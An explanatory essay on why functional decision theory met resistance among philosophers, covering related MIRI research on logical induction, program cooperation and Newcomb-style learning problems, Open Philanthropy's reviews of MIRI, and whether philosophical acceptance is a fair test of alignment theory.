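Four explanations of FDT's reception recur: the theory is wrong, the paper was poor, the two sides were asking different questions, or the discipline is biased. All four can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

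| Explanation | What it predicts | Facts that fit | Facts that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong theory | Experts will object to FDT however well someone presents it | MacAskill and Schwarz reject its advice; it has no known academic converts | The referee's main complaint was about presentation |
| Poor paper | A more careful defence of FDT can pass peer review | The *Journal of Philosophy* published one; FDT's supporters accept many of the referee's complaints | Publication brought no known converts |
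| Different question | Critics will like FDT as a design for agents but deny that its acts are rational | Garfinkel and Easwaran say something close to this | Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the acts are rational |
| Biased discipline | Journals will exclude outsiders or views like FDT; specialists will share an unargued assumption | Decision theorists favour two boxes far more than other philosophers do | Academic presses and journals have published similar views |

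The best explanation for the journal's rejection of the 2017 paper is that the paper was poor. Schwarz himself gave this explanation, though he might have given it even if he had been prejudiced against outsiders. But Levinstein and Soares's 2020 paper supports his explanation, because it passed peer review with the same gap in its treatment of counterpossibles. The quality of the 2017 paper can't explain why the 2020 paper also persuaded no academics, as far as is known.

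FDT's lack of converts among philosophers does little to show whether the theory is false or only unfinished. Even if its main idea were correct, philosophers would have good reason not to adopt a theory that lacks a rule for its central supposition. The objections to FDT's advice in cases like Bomb bear more directly on whether it is false, but its supporters have heard those objections and still accept the advice.

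The two sides still disagree about which acts are rational. Easwaran tried to settle the dispute by saying that they were answering different questions, but Yudkowsky and Schmied rejected this. If that were all that divided them, the dispute should have faded once someone pointed it out. The difference between the questions does explain why some critics are friendly to FDT as a guide to design.

There is little evidence for one charge of bias, that philosophers shut out ideas like FDT. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of an academic collection on the subject, describes a chapter in which Preston Greene applies his success-first approach to dispositions. The resulting theory recommends taking one box even when both are transparent, which is among FDT's most disputed verdicts. Gauthier and McClennen had also published books defending related ideas.

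A shared mistake is harder to rule out, because specialists could all make it and still publish people who disagree with them. One would expect the lopsided survey result if decision theorists had such a blind spot, but also if they understood the problem better than others. One alignment researcher has argued that academic philosophers lacked the right tools for problems about agents, and that theoretical computer science now supplies them. If the missing tools explained two-boxing, one might expect philosophers who specialise in computing to favour one box more than their colleagues do. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives figures for 18 of them, of whom 22% favoured one box and 50% favoured two. This doesn't support the suggestion, though the group is too small to settle the question and philosophers of computing may not know much theoretical computer science.

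All four explanations assume that philosophers have considered FDT and decided against it, but many may never have read about it. Two-fifths of the survey's respondents gave no view even on Newcomb's problem, which is decades older and far better known. Silence from a decision theorist who studied FDT carefully and then dropped it would be some evidence against the theory, but silence from one who has never read about it is not. Nobody has counted how many decision theorists are in each group.

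## How has related work fared with judges from other fields?

MIRI's researchers and people close to them have also published on logic, game theory and machine learning, often starting from the same puzzles about prediction and self-reference that led to FDT. Logicians and computer scientists have accepted some of this work, and a large charitable funder paid outside experts to review a sample of it. A referee can accept a theorem by checking its proof, without deciding how many boxes a rational agent would take in Newcomb's problem.

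### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

Demski's reply to the charge that FDT's probabilities are incoherent relied on logical induction, which MIRI's researchers set out in *Logical Induction* (2016). Logical induction addresses an old difficulty in probability theory, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from basic mathematics, so the standard rules require a reasoner to be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who has not calculated the digit would more sensibly give the claim a probability of about 10%.

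Their solution treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A reasoner who gives the statement a probability of 10% will buy or sell the share for 10 cents. She adjusts her prices each day as a theorem prover slowly works out which statements are true. A trader exploits her if his possible winnings grow without limit while his possible losses do not. She is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit her.

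If she kept pricing shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader could keep selling them to her and pay out on only about one in ten. If her price for some statement swung up and down forever, a trader could buy low and sell high. To avoid exploitation, she has to notice the pattern in the digits and eventually settle on a price for each statement. Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve desirable properties of reasoning about unproved mathematics. They designed logical inductors around two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow. They also prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover.

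MIRI reported in August 2017 that its researchers had presented this work at the 16th Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), for people who study reasoning in logic, computer science, economics and philosophy. Specialists there could judge the method as an answer to a problem that Good, Hacking and others had worked on for decades. Garrabrant and colleagues call the method a partial solution.

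The success of logical induction does not carry over to FDT. A logical inductor's probabilities become coherent in the limit, so the probability of any statement that the theorem prover refutes must fall to zero. An agent whose function outputs "one box" will eventually assign zero probability to "my function outputs 'two boxes'", which brings back the problem that Schwarz raised. Until then, as Demski acknowledged, logical induction supports only evidential supposition.

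### Programs that read each other's code

FDT's supporters say that an agent should cooperate with a psychological twin in a prisoner's dilemma. Computer scientists had studied a similar question about two programs that play the game once and can read each other's code before they move. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that a program can safely cooperate if it first checks that its opponent's code is identical to its own. But if two such programs differ even trivially, both defect.

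Researchers at MIRI studied a more flexible program, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of it might seem bound to get stuck, each waiting for the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows why they do not:

1. The copies are identical, so they make the same move. If there is a proof that they cooperate, each will find it and cooperate.
2. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself.
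3. So the system can prove that the copies cooperate. Each copy finds the proof, and both cooperate.

The early versions of this argument used idealised programs that no computer could run. MIRI acknowledged that some readers worried that not all the results would hold for finite computations. Critch, then at MIRI, proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources in a 2016 preprint and used it to show that real programs can cooperate in this way. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the work online in April 2019. Critch adds in the abstract of *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019) that these programs are unexploitable, meaning that they never cooperate with an opponent who defects.

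A logic journal has accepted a proof that programs can cooperate by reasoning about each other, and the proof does not require supposing that a true mathematical statement is false. The theorem describes what certain programs do and does not imply that anyone ought to act like them, so it does not support FDT. A causal decision theorist could enter such a program in a tournament, because her opponents will read the code after she has written it and her choice of code affects their moves.

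The program also behaves differently from an FDT agent. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and so cooperates too. An FDT agent would defect, since the opponent's move does not depend on its own.

Work on such programs has continued. Critch (2022) set out ten open problems and argued that game theory "remains ill-equipped" to study agents that can read one another's code. *Parametric Open Source Games*, by Todorov, t Napel and Müller, adapts the idea to systems that learn, and is listed on the 2026 site of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Its players choose lists of numbers, like the settings of a neural network, and each player's behaviour can depend on the numbers the others chose. These researchers can study what programs can do when they read one another without taking a side on FDT.

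### Learning to play against a predictor

Machine-learning researchers have also asked what a system would learn to do if it faced Newcomb's problem repeatedly. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied programs that learn by trial and error. Such a program keeps revising its estimate of the average reward from each action and comes to favour the action with the higher estimate.

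In their version of the problem, the predictor knows how likely the program is to take one box but not what it will do on a given occasion. Let p be the probability that it takes one box. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5, so the average rewards are:

One-boxing: 10p

Two-boxing: 10p + 5

Whatever p is, two-boxing pays 5 more, and the program learns to do it more often. But as p falls, the opaque box is full less often. The program's average reward over both actions is

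p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

which is 10 for a program that always takes one box and 5 for one that never does. If the program goes on trying both actions and settles down at all, it settles on two-boxing and earns half of what it could have.

Bell and colleagues prove more generally that, under broad conditions, a learner of this kind can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one where every action it takes is the best available given that it follows that policy. Philosophers had already proposed ratifiability as a standard for rational choice. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. Some common learning programs nearly always take whichever action currently looks best, so they can't settle on that policy or any other. A program that stops exploring may get stuck on one-boxing, because it no longer finds out that two-boxing would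 pay more.

The same learning method can end up choosing like a causal agent or like an evidential one, depending on what the predictor forecasts. Bell and colleagues point out in a footnote that in most versions of Newcomb's problem the predictor forecasts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and that an ordinary learning model can represent those versions. With the usual 99% accuracy, one-boxing pays far more on average, so a program would learn to one-box, as an evidential agent would.

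NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted Bell and colleagues' paper as a poster in 2021. One of them was an independent researcher, so the lack of an academic post did not prevent acceptance. The reviewers did not have to judge whether one-boxing is rational, because Bell and colleagues define the best policy as the one with the highest expected reward. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which generalises their set-up, describes one-boxing as clearly optimal once the problem is formalised. A philosopher who favours two-boxing could accept the mathematics but object that the definition assumes the answer, because it ranks policies and she wants to rank acts.

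The paper is more useful as evidence on whether such problems matter in practice. Schwarz thought that situations like Newcomb's problem practically never arise. Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. If other drivers know that a car model is cautious, they cut in front of it, so the results of careful driving depend on the car's general policy as well as on what it does at that moment. The paper cites reports that people already do this. Schwarz could answer that this is ordinary reputation, since careful driving today causes people to cut in tomorrow. But a learning algorithm that credits each reward to its latest action will miss that effect, and a designer has to deal with the result whichever decision theory she accepts.

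### FDT in the hands of computer scientists

Some computer scientists have written about FDT directly. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes causal, evidential and functional decision theory in one formal language. An ordinary causal graph has a variable for what the agent does. A mechanised graph adds a variable for the agent's decision rule, so other variables can depend on the rule and not only on the act. The added variables also allow a formal definition of updatelessness, as a feature of the question someone asks of the graph. The paper answers part of the complaint that nobody had written FDT up as precisely as its rivals. It does not establish which graph is correct, so a user still has to decide what depends on the agent's rule.

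Other work looks for FDT's answers by a different route. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, begin with an agent who thinks she may be inside the predictor's simulation. If she is, her choice *causes* the predictor to fill or not fill the box. Let s be her probability that she is simulated, and suppose she wants the real agent to get as much money as possible. Then a causal agent can compare two gains:

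From one-boxing, if she is simulated: s × $1,000,000

From two-boxing, if she is real: (1 − s) × $1,000

One-boxing is better if s is above about one in a thousand. Cooper and colleagues study how far this approach generalises. Where it works, a causal theorist can recommend one-boxing without appealing to subjunctive dependence, which would remove one reason for adopting FDT. But the approach requires the simulated agent to care about someone else's money, and Dai doubted that a selfish person would.

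Newcomb's problem was still being studied in 2026, when *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* described causal and evidential agents as both failing to capture the problem's causal structure. Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar criticism, but this paper's solution comes from infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent considers a set of probability distributions and guards against the worst of them. Researchers can therefore accept much of FDT's case against its rivals without adopting FDT.

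### Taking money from causal decision theorists

In January 2021 the *Philosophical Quarterly* published *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, by the computer scientists Oesterheld and Conitzer. They argued against causal decision theory and wanted a stronger case than Newcomb's problem, one in which a causal agent volunteers to lose money.

In Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each. The buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not buy, and his predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box she buys has only a 25% chance of containing money, so on average she loses:

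0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

She should apparently keep her dollar. But a causal agent treats the contents of the boxes as settled. Let p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities, before she chooses, that the seller predicted she would buy the first box or the second, and let p₀ be her probability that he predicted she would buy neither. Then:

P(money in the first box) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in the second box) = p₀ + p₁

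These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is at least 0.5. By her calculation, that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and she buys it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday the seller offers, for $0.20, not to show her the boxes on Tuesday. She knows that she would buy a box on Tuesday and expects that she would lose $0.25 by doing so, so she pays. She has lost $0.20 for certain, when she could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*, and they have long used Dutch book arguments to defend the standard rules of probability and expected utility.

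The seller can still profit if, as a causal theorist might object, nobody can predict her so well, because he needs to do only slightly better than chance. If he is right 55% of the time, he can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then thinks that one of them is worth at least $0.05 more than its price, but on average she loses $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or 5.5 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

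The buyer might instead toss a coin, but Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a seller who can see her do so could empty both boxes. They also consider changes to the theory. If the buyer follows the plan she would have committed to on Monday, she avoids the certain loss, but she still buys a box when Tuesday's offer comes alone. If she considers several probability distributions and judges each option by its worst case, she declines both boxes and can still take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. They nevertheless call Adversarial Offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory.

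In a blog post, *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replied that they had refuted a version of the theory that he does not hold. They let the buyer choose by the probabilities she had before deliberating. On his version, a choice must still look best when she makes it. As she becomes confident that she will buy the first box, she also becomes confident that the money is in the second, so buying the first no longer looks best. The same reasoning rules out buying the second. Buying nothing is ruled out too, because she would then expect money in both. Schwarz concludes that she should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she picks a full box at least half the time and makes a profit, so she does better than an evidential agent who buys nothing.

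If the seller *can* foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box. But he can also understand someone who says that no option is rationally recommended here, and that an agent who knows she will foolishly buy a box may as well pay the $0.20. This avoids the charge that causal decision theory recommends a certain loss, but it leaves some agents without advice. These include any computer program whose code the seller has read, which is the kind of agent Oesterheld and Conitzer had in mind.

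Schwarz was more troubled by a similar case from the philosopher Gallow, whose *Escaping the Cycle* presents a choice in which causal decision theory seems to lead to exploitation and long-run poverty. An agent takes one of three boxes arranged in a circle, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next box. A reliable predictor has left nothing in the box she will end up with, put $100 in the box after it, and attached a $100 debt to the box before it. If she keeps her box, she breaks even, but she will then believe that the next box holds $100 and wish she had swapped. If she swaps, she loses $60 but believes she has escaped a $100 debt. A causal agent therefore swaps every time. Gallow urges caution about concluding that the theory is false, and Schwarz compares the case to Newcomb's problem, where the set-up favours evidential agents.

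The publication of *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* is evidence that philosophy journals will consider AI researchers' work on this subject. The paper's task was easier than Yudkowsky and Soares's, because it attacks one established theory with a case in which every probability is explicit, and does not have to defend a replacement. If its argument succeeds, it helps every theory that recommends declining the boxes. The paper lists Levinstein and Soares's theory, evidential decision theory, and the theories of Spohn and Poellinger among these.

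### What a funder's reviewers concluded

None of these referees had to say whether the work would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked that question in 2016 when deciding how much to give MIRI. It found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate because the work did not fit into any one academic field and few people were clearly qualified to judge it.

MIRI chose five papers and results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. At the funder's request, it favoured work by newer staff, to show what additional researchers might produce. Four were about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and the other was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. None was about decision theory. MIRI had not yet written up one of the results, logical induction, and asked the funder to keep it confidential.

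Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, reviewed logical induction, after hearing a presentation. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research might make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss the work's quality and relevance.

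Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unremarkable. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems on MIRI's agent foundations agenda would be crucial for reducing risks from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's potential particularly tentative, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, was the most optimistic.

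The reviewers did not see FDT, so the judgement about progress does not apply to it. The judgement about relevance applies more directly, because decision theory was part of the same agenda. If the advisers were right, FDT could be the correct theory of rational choice and still do little to make AI safer.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions than they had time for. If MIRI was right, their low opinion is weak evidence that the work was poor. But it would then also be hard for anyone outside MIRI to find out whether the work is good, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the reviews.

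The funder gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have allowed MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) announced this as the largest grant it had received to date. The funder's reasons included uncertainty about its own assessment, MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem, and the value of having researchers who think differently from the rest of the field. Part of the money was to compensate senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

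A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, since it had by then made several others in the area. It said that it would not normally give a laboratory so much because of one review, and that it was still sceptical given the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it had become more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

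The larger grant did not mean that the sceptics had changed their minds, because a funder can sensibly pay for research that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further two-year grant of $2,652,500, made that February. Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI had changed little.

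## Is acceptance by an established discipline a fair test of alignment theory?

Open Philanthropy's advisers asked whether MIRI's research would make AI safer. Reviewers for philosophy journals don't have to consider that, and Schwarz had to decide whether the FDT paper was good philosophy. A theory could meet one of these standards and fail the other, so it matters what FDT's supporters wanted it for. They have described its purpose in several ways.

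### What alignment researchers wanted from decision theory

In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein argued that neither of the two standard decision theories describes an ideal procedure for artificial systems to approximate, and they hoped to find one that did. If engineers copy a theory into a machine, any mistake in it goes into the machine too.

In *Comment on decision theory* (2018), Bensinger gave a different reason for MIRI's study of the subject. He wrote that counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination puzzled its researchers, who took this as a sign that nobody yet understands what good reasoning is. He denied that the aim was to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". He granted that someone might build a machine that reasons about probabilities without knowing probability theory, since evolution produced human beings that way. But a designer who worked like this would be "flying blind",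 unable to tell in advance which designs were promising, predict how a given design would behave, or trace a fault to its cause. Bensinger compared decision theory to the law of gravity, which does not tell anyone how to build a rocket but makes the job far easier.

He also quoted Soares, who described the problem as a search. A function f scores each action an AI could take next by how good the universe is if the AI takes it, and the AI has to find an action with a high score. Soares wanted decision theory to identify the right f, because "if the AI takes this action" can mean more than one thing. In Newcomb's problem, an AI that searches perfectly will still take both boxes if its designers gave it causal decision theory's f instead of FDT's.

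Wei Dai, in *On the purposes of decision theory research* (2019), listed four purposes: to learn about the nature of rationality and philosophy, to understand how a flawed decision procedure might make an AI fail, to make progress on puzzles such as free will, and to strengthen the foundations of human rationality. Only the second is specific to AI. He did not expect human researchers to solve decision theory so completely that designers could stop asking whether an AI can find and fix flaws in its own decision procedure. He thought a very capable AI should use its computing power to look for such flaws before relying on any particular theory.

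One reader asked how anyone could trust an AI to correct itself if nobody could check it for flaws. Dai replied that there is no formal definition of a flaw to check against, and that any definition might itself be flawed. He compared the task to factoring a large number, where looking for a general method is easier than factoring by hand. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* likewise argues that people can delegate the understanding of decision theory to AI. Another reader objected that this was circular, because designers would need a safe AI to solve the problem and might need the solution to make the AI safe. Dai did not know how to avoid leaving some of the problem to AI without a worldwide agreement to wait, which he thought was unattainable.

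Rohin Shah, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind, found Bensinger's account sensible but did not plan to work on decision theory. He doubted that agent foundations would help much with the first powerful AI systems, because those systems might not resemble the ideal reasoners that MIRI studied and researchers might not finish the theory in time. He thought updateless decision theory and logical induction had little to do with understanding the game-playing programs AlphaGo and OpenAI Five. Another commenter answered that older theories, including causal decision theory and probability theory, had a lot to do with how people build such programs, so MIRI's theories might one day play a similar role. Shah said this would surprise him if powerful AI came soon. He expected people to align moderately powerful systems by working directly on machine-learning methods, then use those systems to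 help finish the theory. But he found it plausible that much more powerful systems would require the theory.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted the justifications for MIRI's theoretical agenda into four:

- *Incidental utility*: the research teaches something useful for safety, whether or not other research would teach more.
- *Deconfusion*: nobody can hope to align advanced AI while researchers remain so confused about what agents are.
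- *Precise specification*: the research will yield a theory exact enough to build at least one AI whose reasoning its designers understand.
- *Prediction*: the research will yield a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI will do, however its makers built it.

Rice and Manheim attribute the first argument to Dai and the second to several people at MIRI, including Bensinger and Yudkowsky. They found no MIRI researcher who made the fourth, though some critics seemed to think MIRI was relying on it. How much a philosopher's verdict matters depends on the argument. A false theory can't serve as a specification, but it might still reduce confusion if it shows clearly where the existing theories fail.

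### Reasons to let philosophers judge

Yudkowsky and Soares submitted their account of which acts are rational to a philosophy journal, so they can't fairly complain that philosophers assessed it. In his exchange with Garfinkel, Bensinger called these problems natural ones for academic philosophers to attempt. He partly blamed MIRI for the poor communication, saying it was not very good at talking with philosophers and had never put as much effort into it as he wished.

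Philosophers also know things that alignment researchers may not. Schwarz knew Joyce's theorem well enough to see that FDT appears to violate some of its conditions. Outsiders are also more likely to question assumptions that people who have discussed an idea together for years tend to take for granted. Not all the critics are hostile. Bentham's Bulldog reports that many analytic philosophers like the rationalist movement, but that nearly all of these sympathisers complain about its philosophical errors, especially in decision theory. He offers no survey to support this, but sympathisers have less reason than rivals to invent faults.

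The best reason for an outside check is that the field has no agreed standard of its own. Rice and Manheim found that the arguments for MIRI's agenda were scattered across private conversations and online forums, and that researchers disagreed about how the work would reduce risk. A defender with four justifications available can answer the failure of any one by switching to another. If a critic shows that FDT is too vague to program, the defender can say that its purpose was to reduce confusion. If people seem as confused as before, the defender can say that the work has some incidental use. Authors who submit a paper to a journal have to commit to a claim that others can find false.

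In a 2016 passage that Rice and Manheim quote, Yudkowsky wrote that the techniques people eventually use in a safe AI will probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He may be right about some reviewers. But a poor idea would also leave reviewers unimpressed, so researchers who discount that reaction for this reason need another way to find their mistakes.

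### Reasons to doubt that they are judging the right thing

Schwarz's standards for publication were significance, clarity, scholarship and sound argument. None of them concerns whether a result would help anyone build a safe system, and some can count against a useful result. For example, he faulted the paper for not explaining how FDT differed from the theories of Fisher and Gauthier, but an engineer might be glad that several people had independently reached much the same rule. Philosophers also test a theory against their intuitions about cases, and a designer doesn't need to satisfy those intuitions.

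But Schwarz also assessed FDT as a design. He wrote that comparing theories in light of the problems their followers are likely to face in effect asks which decision rule an engineer should give an agent so that it gets the most utility over its lifetime. He then argued that FDT might not be the best choice even by this standard. An engineer would be foolish to build an FDT agent for a world in which somebody punishes FDT agents. An FDT agent also considers what would follow if the *theory* gave a different output everywhere, whereas the engineer controls only the agent she is building. Schwarz also considered whether evolution should have favoured creatures that refuse blackmail and cooperate with their own kind, since such situations have been common in evolutionary history. He replied that evolution could produce the same behaviour by changing what the creatures care about. Philosophers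 can therefore judge a theory as a design if someone asks them to, but they don't make that judgement when they approve a paper for a journal.

Academics also disagree about what decision theory is for. Buchak's (2009) review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* lists three uses. People use the theory to guide their own choices, and theorists use it to assess other people's choices and to predict and explain them. *The End of Decision Theory* rejects the common view that the theory should tell people how to decide. It argues that the theory describes how a certain kind of idealised decider does decide, and is valuable because it helps explain what happens in the real world. *How not to do decision theory*, a review of the subject's place in economics, notes that the field has never been entirely unified, and judges its non-normative branch by whether it gives useful predictions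 and ways to understand the world. Rejection by the discipline could therefore mean that FDT gives bad advice, that it describes no interesting kind of agent, or that it predicts nothing, and each of these would matter to a different part of alignment research.

Philosophers agree so rarely that we can learn little from their failure to agree on a theory. Dai thought this was less of a problem in decision theory than in most of philosophy. He wrote in *On the purposes of decision theory research* that a proposal has to solve so many problems at once that people can more easily tell when someone has made clear progress. But he conceded that the lack of clear progress in recent years might count against his view.

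A verdict on whether FDT is correct also covers only part of what its supporters need. Suppose that FDT can serve as a specification only if it is correct, researchers finish it in time, it applies to the systems that people actually build, and designers use it. Give each of these a chance of 50% if the ones before it hold, which is an invented figure. The chance that FDT helps is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

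The total would rise to about 11% if philosophers' approval raised the chance that FDT is correct to 90%, and fall to about 1% if their rejection lowered that chance to 10%. On these figures, approval would less than double the total, while a well-founded rejection would cut it by four-fifths. Academic opinion is therefore a better way to rule out a specification than to show that one will be useful.

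The calculation does not apply to deconfusion, which does not require a correct theory. It also does not account for harm. Dai has argued that this kind of research might do damage if it makes AI more capable sooner, a risk for which no philosophy journal would reject a paper. Rice and Manheim report that he gave this risk as a reason for having stopped working on decision theory.

### Which objections matter to a designer?

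The objections to FDT do not all lose their force when the aim changes from judging acts to building or understanding an AI.

| Objection | If the aim is to design an AI | If the aim is to understand AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| The paper leaves out Fisher and Gauthier | Hardly matters | Hardly matters |
| It makes doubtful claims about English conditionals | Hardly matters | Hardly matters |
| It has no method for counterpossibles | Matters | Matters |
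| It has no test for when two processes run the same algorithm | Matters, except for exact copies | Matters |
| It does not define a "fair" problem | Matters, as a question about where the AI will operate | Matters less |
| It tells the agent to take the box with the bomb | Depends on whose interests count | Hardly matters |
| Its updateless version leaves out selfish preferences | Matters little | Matters if AI systems turn out to have them |

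Failing to cite earlier work doesn't change how a program runs, so the omission would matter only if that work contained something a designer could use. Fisher's cutoff for which information counts might be an example.

Schwarz's objection about the ordinary meaning of "if" does not matter to a designer who writes a supposition into code, because the code does not have to match English usage. But Schwarz also complained that the paper switched between two suppositions, and that objection still applies, because the designer has to specify which one the program uses.

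**Counterpossibles.** A programmer can draw the dependency graph for Newcomb's problem by hand, but a system acting in the wider world would have to draw its own. Someone trying to understand an existing AI faces the same difficulty when they ask what else would change if its reasoning had come out differently.

Bensinger could say that this gap is why the research is needed, since counterfactuals are among the things that confused MIRI's researchers. Yudkowsky wrote in the 2016 passage that most of the benefit comes from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they are open. By that measure the paper had some success, because Schwarz and MacAskill could both say exactly what was missing. But the paper claimed to replace causal decision theory, which would be a larger achievement than stating an open problem well.

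FDT's advice is clearest for exact copies of one program that receive identical inputs. If the copies receive different inputs, the version of FDT that chooses a whole policy can still treat them as following one plan. But FDT has no worked-out answer for two systems that were trained separately by different companies and reason in roughly similar ways. A designer who wants her system to deal well with other people's systems needs that answer, so the objection that FDT lacks one is at least as serious for her as for a philosopher.

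**Fairness.** A designer does not need FDT to win every fair problem, only to do well in the problems her system will meet. Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the original game, shows what she has to find out. Assume that this demon never errs. Then a machine built to take one box in the original game has these results, compared with a machine built to take two:

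Gain in each original game: $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000

Loss in each revenge game: $1,001,000 − $1,000 = $1,000,000

The designer should build the one-boxer if it will play the original game at least 1.03 times as often as the revenge game. An agent using the version of FDT that chooses whole policies could do this calculation itself if someone gave it the frequencies. Without a definition of a fair problem, the designer therefore needs facts about the system's surroundings. Until she has one or the other, the claim that FDT wins all fair problems gives her no assurance about any particular machine.

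MacAskill's bomb case separates the designer's interests from the agent's. A designer who values her machines only for what they earn should build them to take the Left box, because that is the better policy in advance. A machine that finds a bomb there is worse off for following its design, but this gives her a reason to change the design only if the machine's own welfare counts. Either kind of machine is possible, and it is useful for someone who wants to understand AI systems to know which kind she is dealing with.

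A careful designer might still reject FDT's advice, because she can't be sure that the predictor is as good as the story says. Suppose there is one chance in a billion that the predictor is a fraud who puts a bomb in Left every time. If D is the loss in dollars when a machine burns, the policies cost about:

Taking Left: 10⁻⁹ × D

Taking Right: $100

Left is now the better policy only if D is below $100 billion, compared with $10²⁶ in MacAskill's version. A designer who compares policies in advance, as FDT does, should therefore have her system take Right if it looks after something worth more than $100 billion. The example is a weaker objection to FDT as a design than as an account of rational choice, because no real designer could be as sure of a predictor as MacAskill's agent is.

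Dai saw no sense in building an AI with the selfish preferences that updateless decision theory leaves out, so a designer may not need the theory to cover them. But if training gives a system such preferences anyway, an updateless theory will describe its choices badly.

### Other ways to test the theory

One test of a theory is whether other researchers build on its results. Other researchers could use logical induction and Critch's theorem about cooperating programs without first being persuaded about Newcomb's problem. Rice and Manheim suggest a demanding version of this test. They call a theory precise if it can support at least two further levels of theory, as in economics, where a theory of individual preferences supports a theory of markets, which in turn supports a theory of inflation and recessions. To pass, FDT would need a rule that determines, from a description of some programs,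 which outputs depend on which, without anyone drawing the graph by hand. Other people would then have to use the rule, perhaps to work out how groups of FDT agents bargain, and use that result for something further. According to Rice and Manheim, Shah expects MIRI's theories always to be too imprecise for this.

Acceptance by philosophers would not show that FDT makes AI safer. Daniel Dewey, who reviewed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy, pointed to AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction. Both are very close in spirit to MIRI's work, but he did not think either had proved applicable to real AI systems.

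John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who does aim for a theory that covers arbitrary agents, compares his goal to statistical mechanics. In principle, a physicist could calculate the behaviour of a gas from quantum mechanics, but in practice she could predict little of interest without statistical mechanics. For FDT to help predict AI behaviour in the same way, AI systems would have to choose as it describes in cases where rival theories recommend something else. Cooperation with an exact copy would not be enough, because evidential decision theory recommends that too. A system that took only one box in Newcomb's problem after seeing that both were full, and also refused to pay in XOR blackmail, would fit FDT but neither causal nor evidential decision theory.

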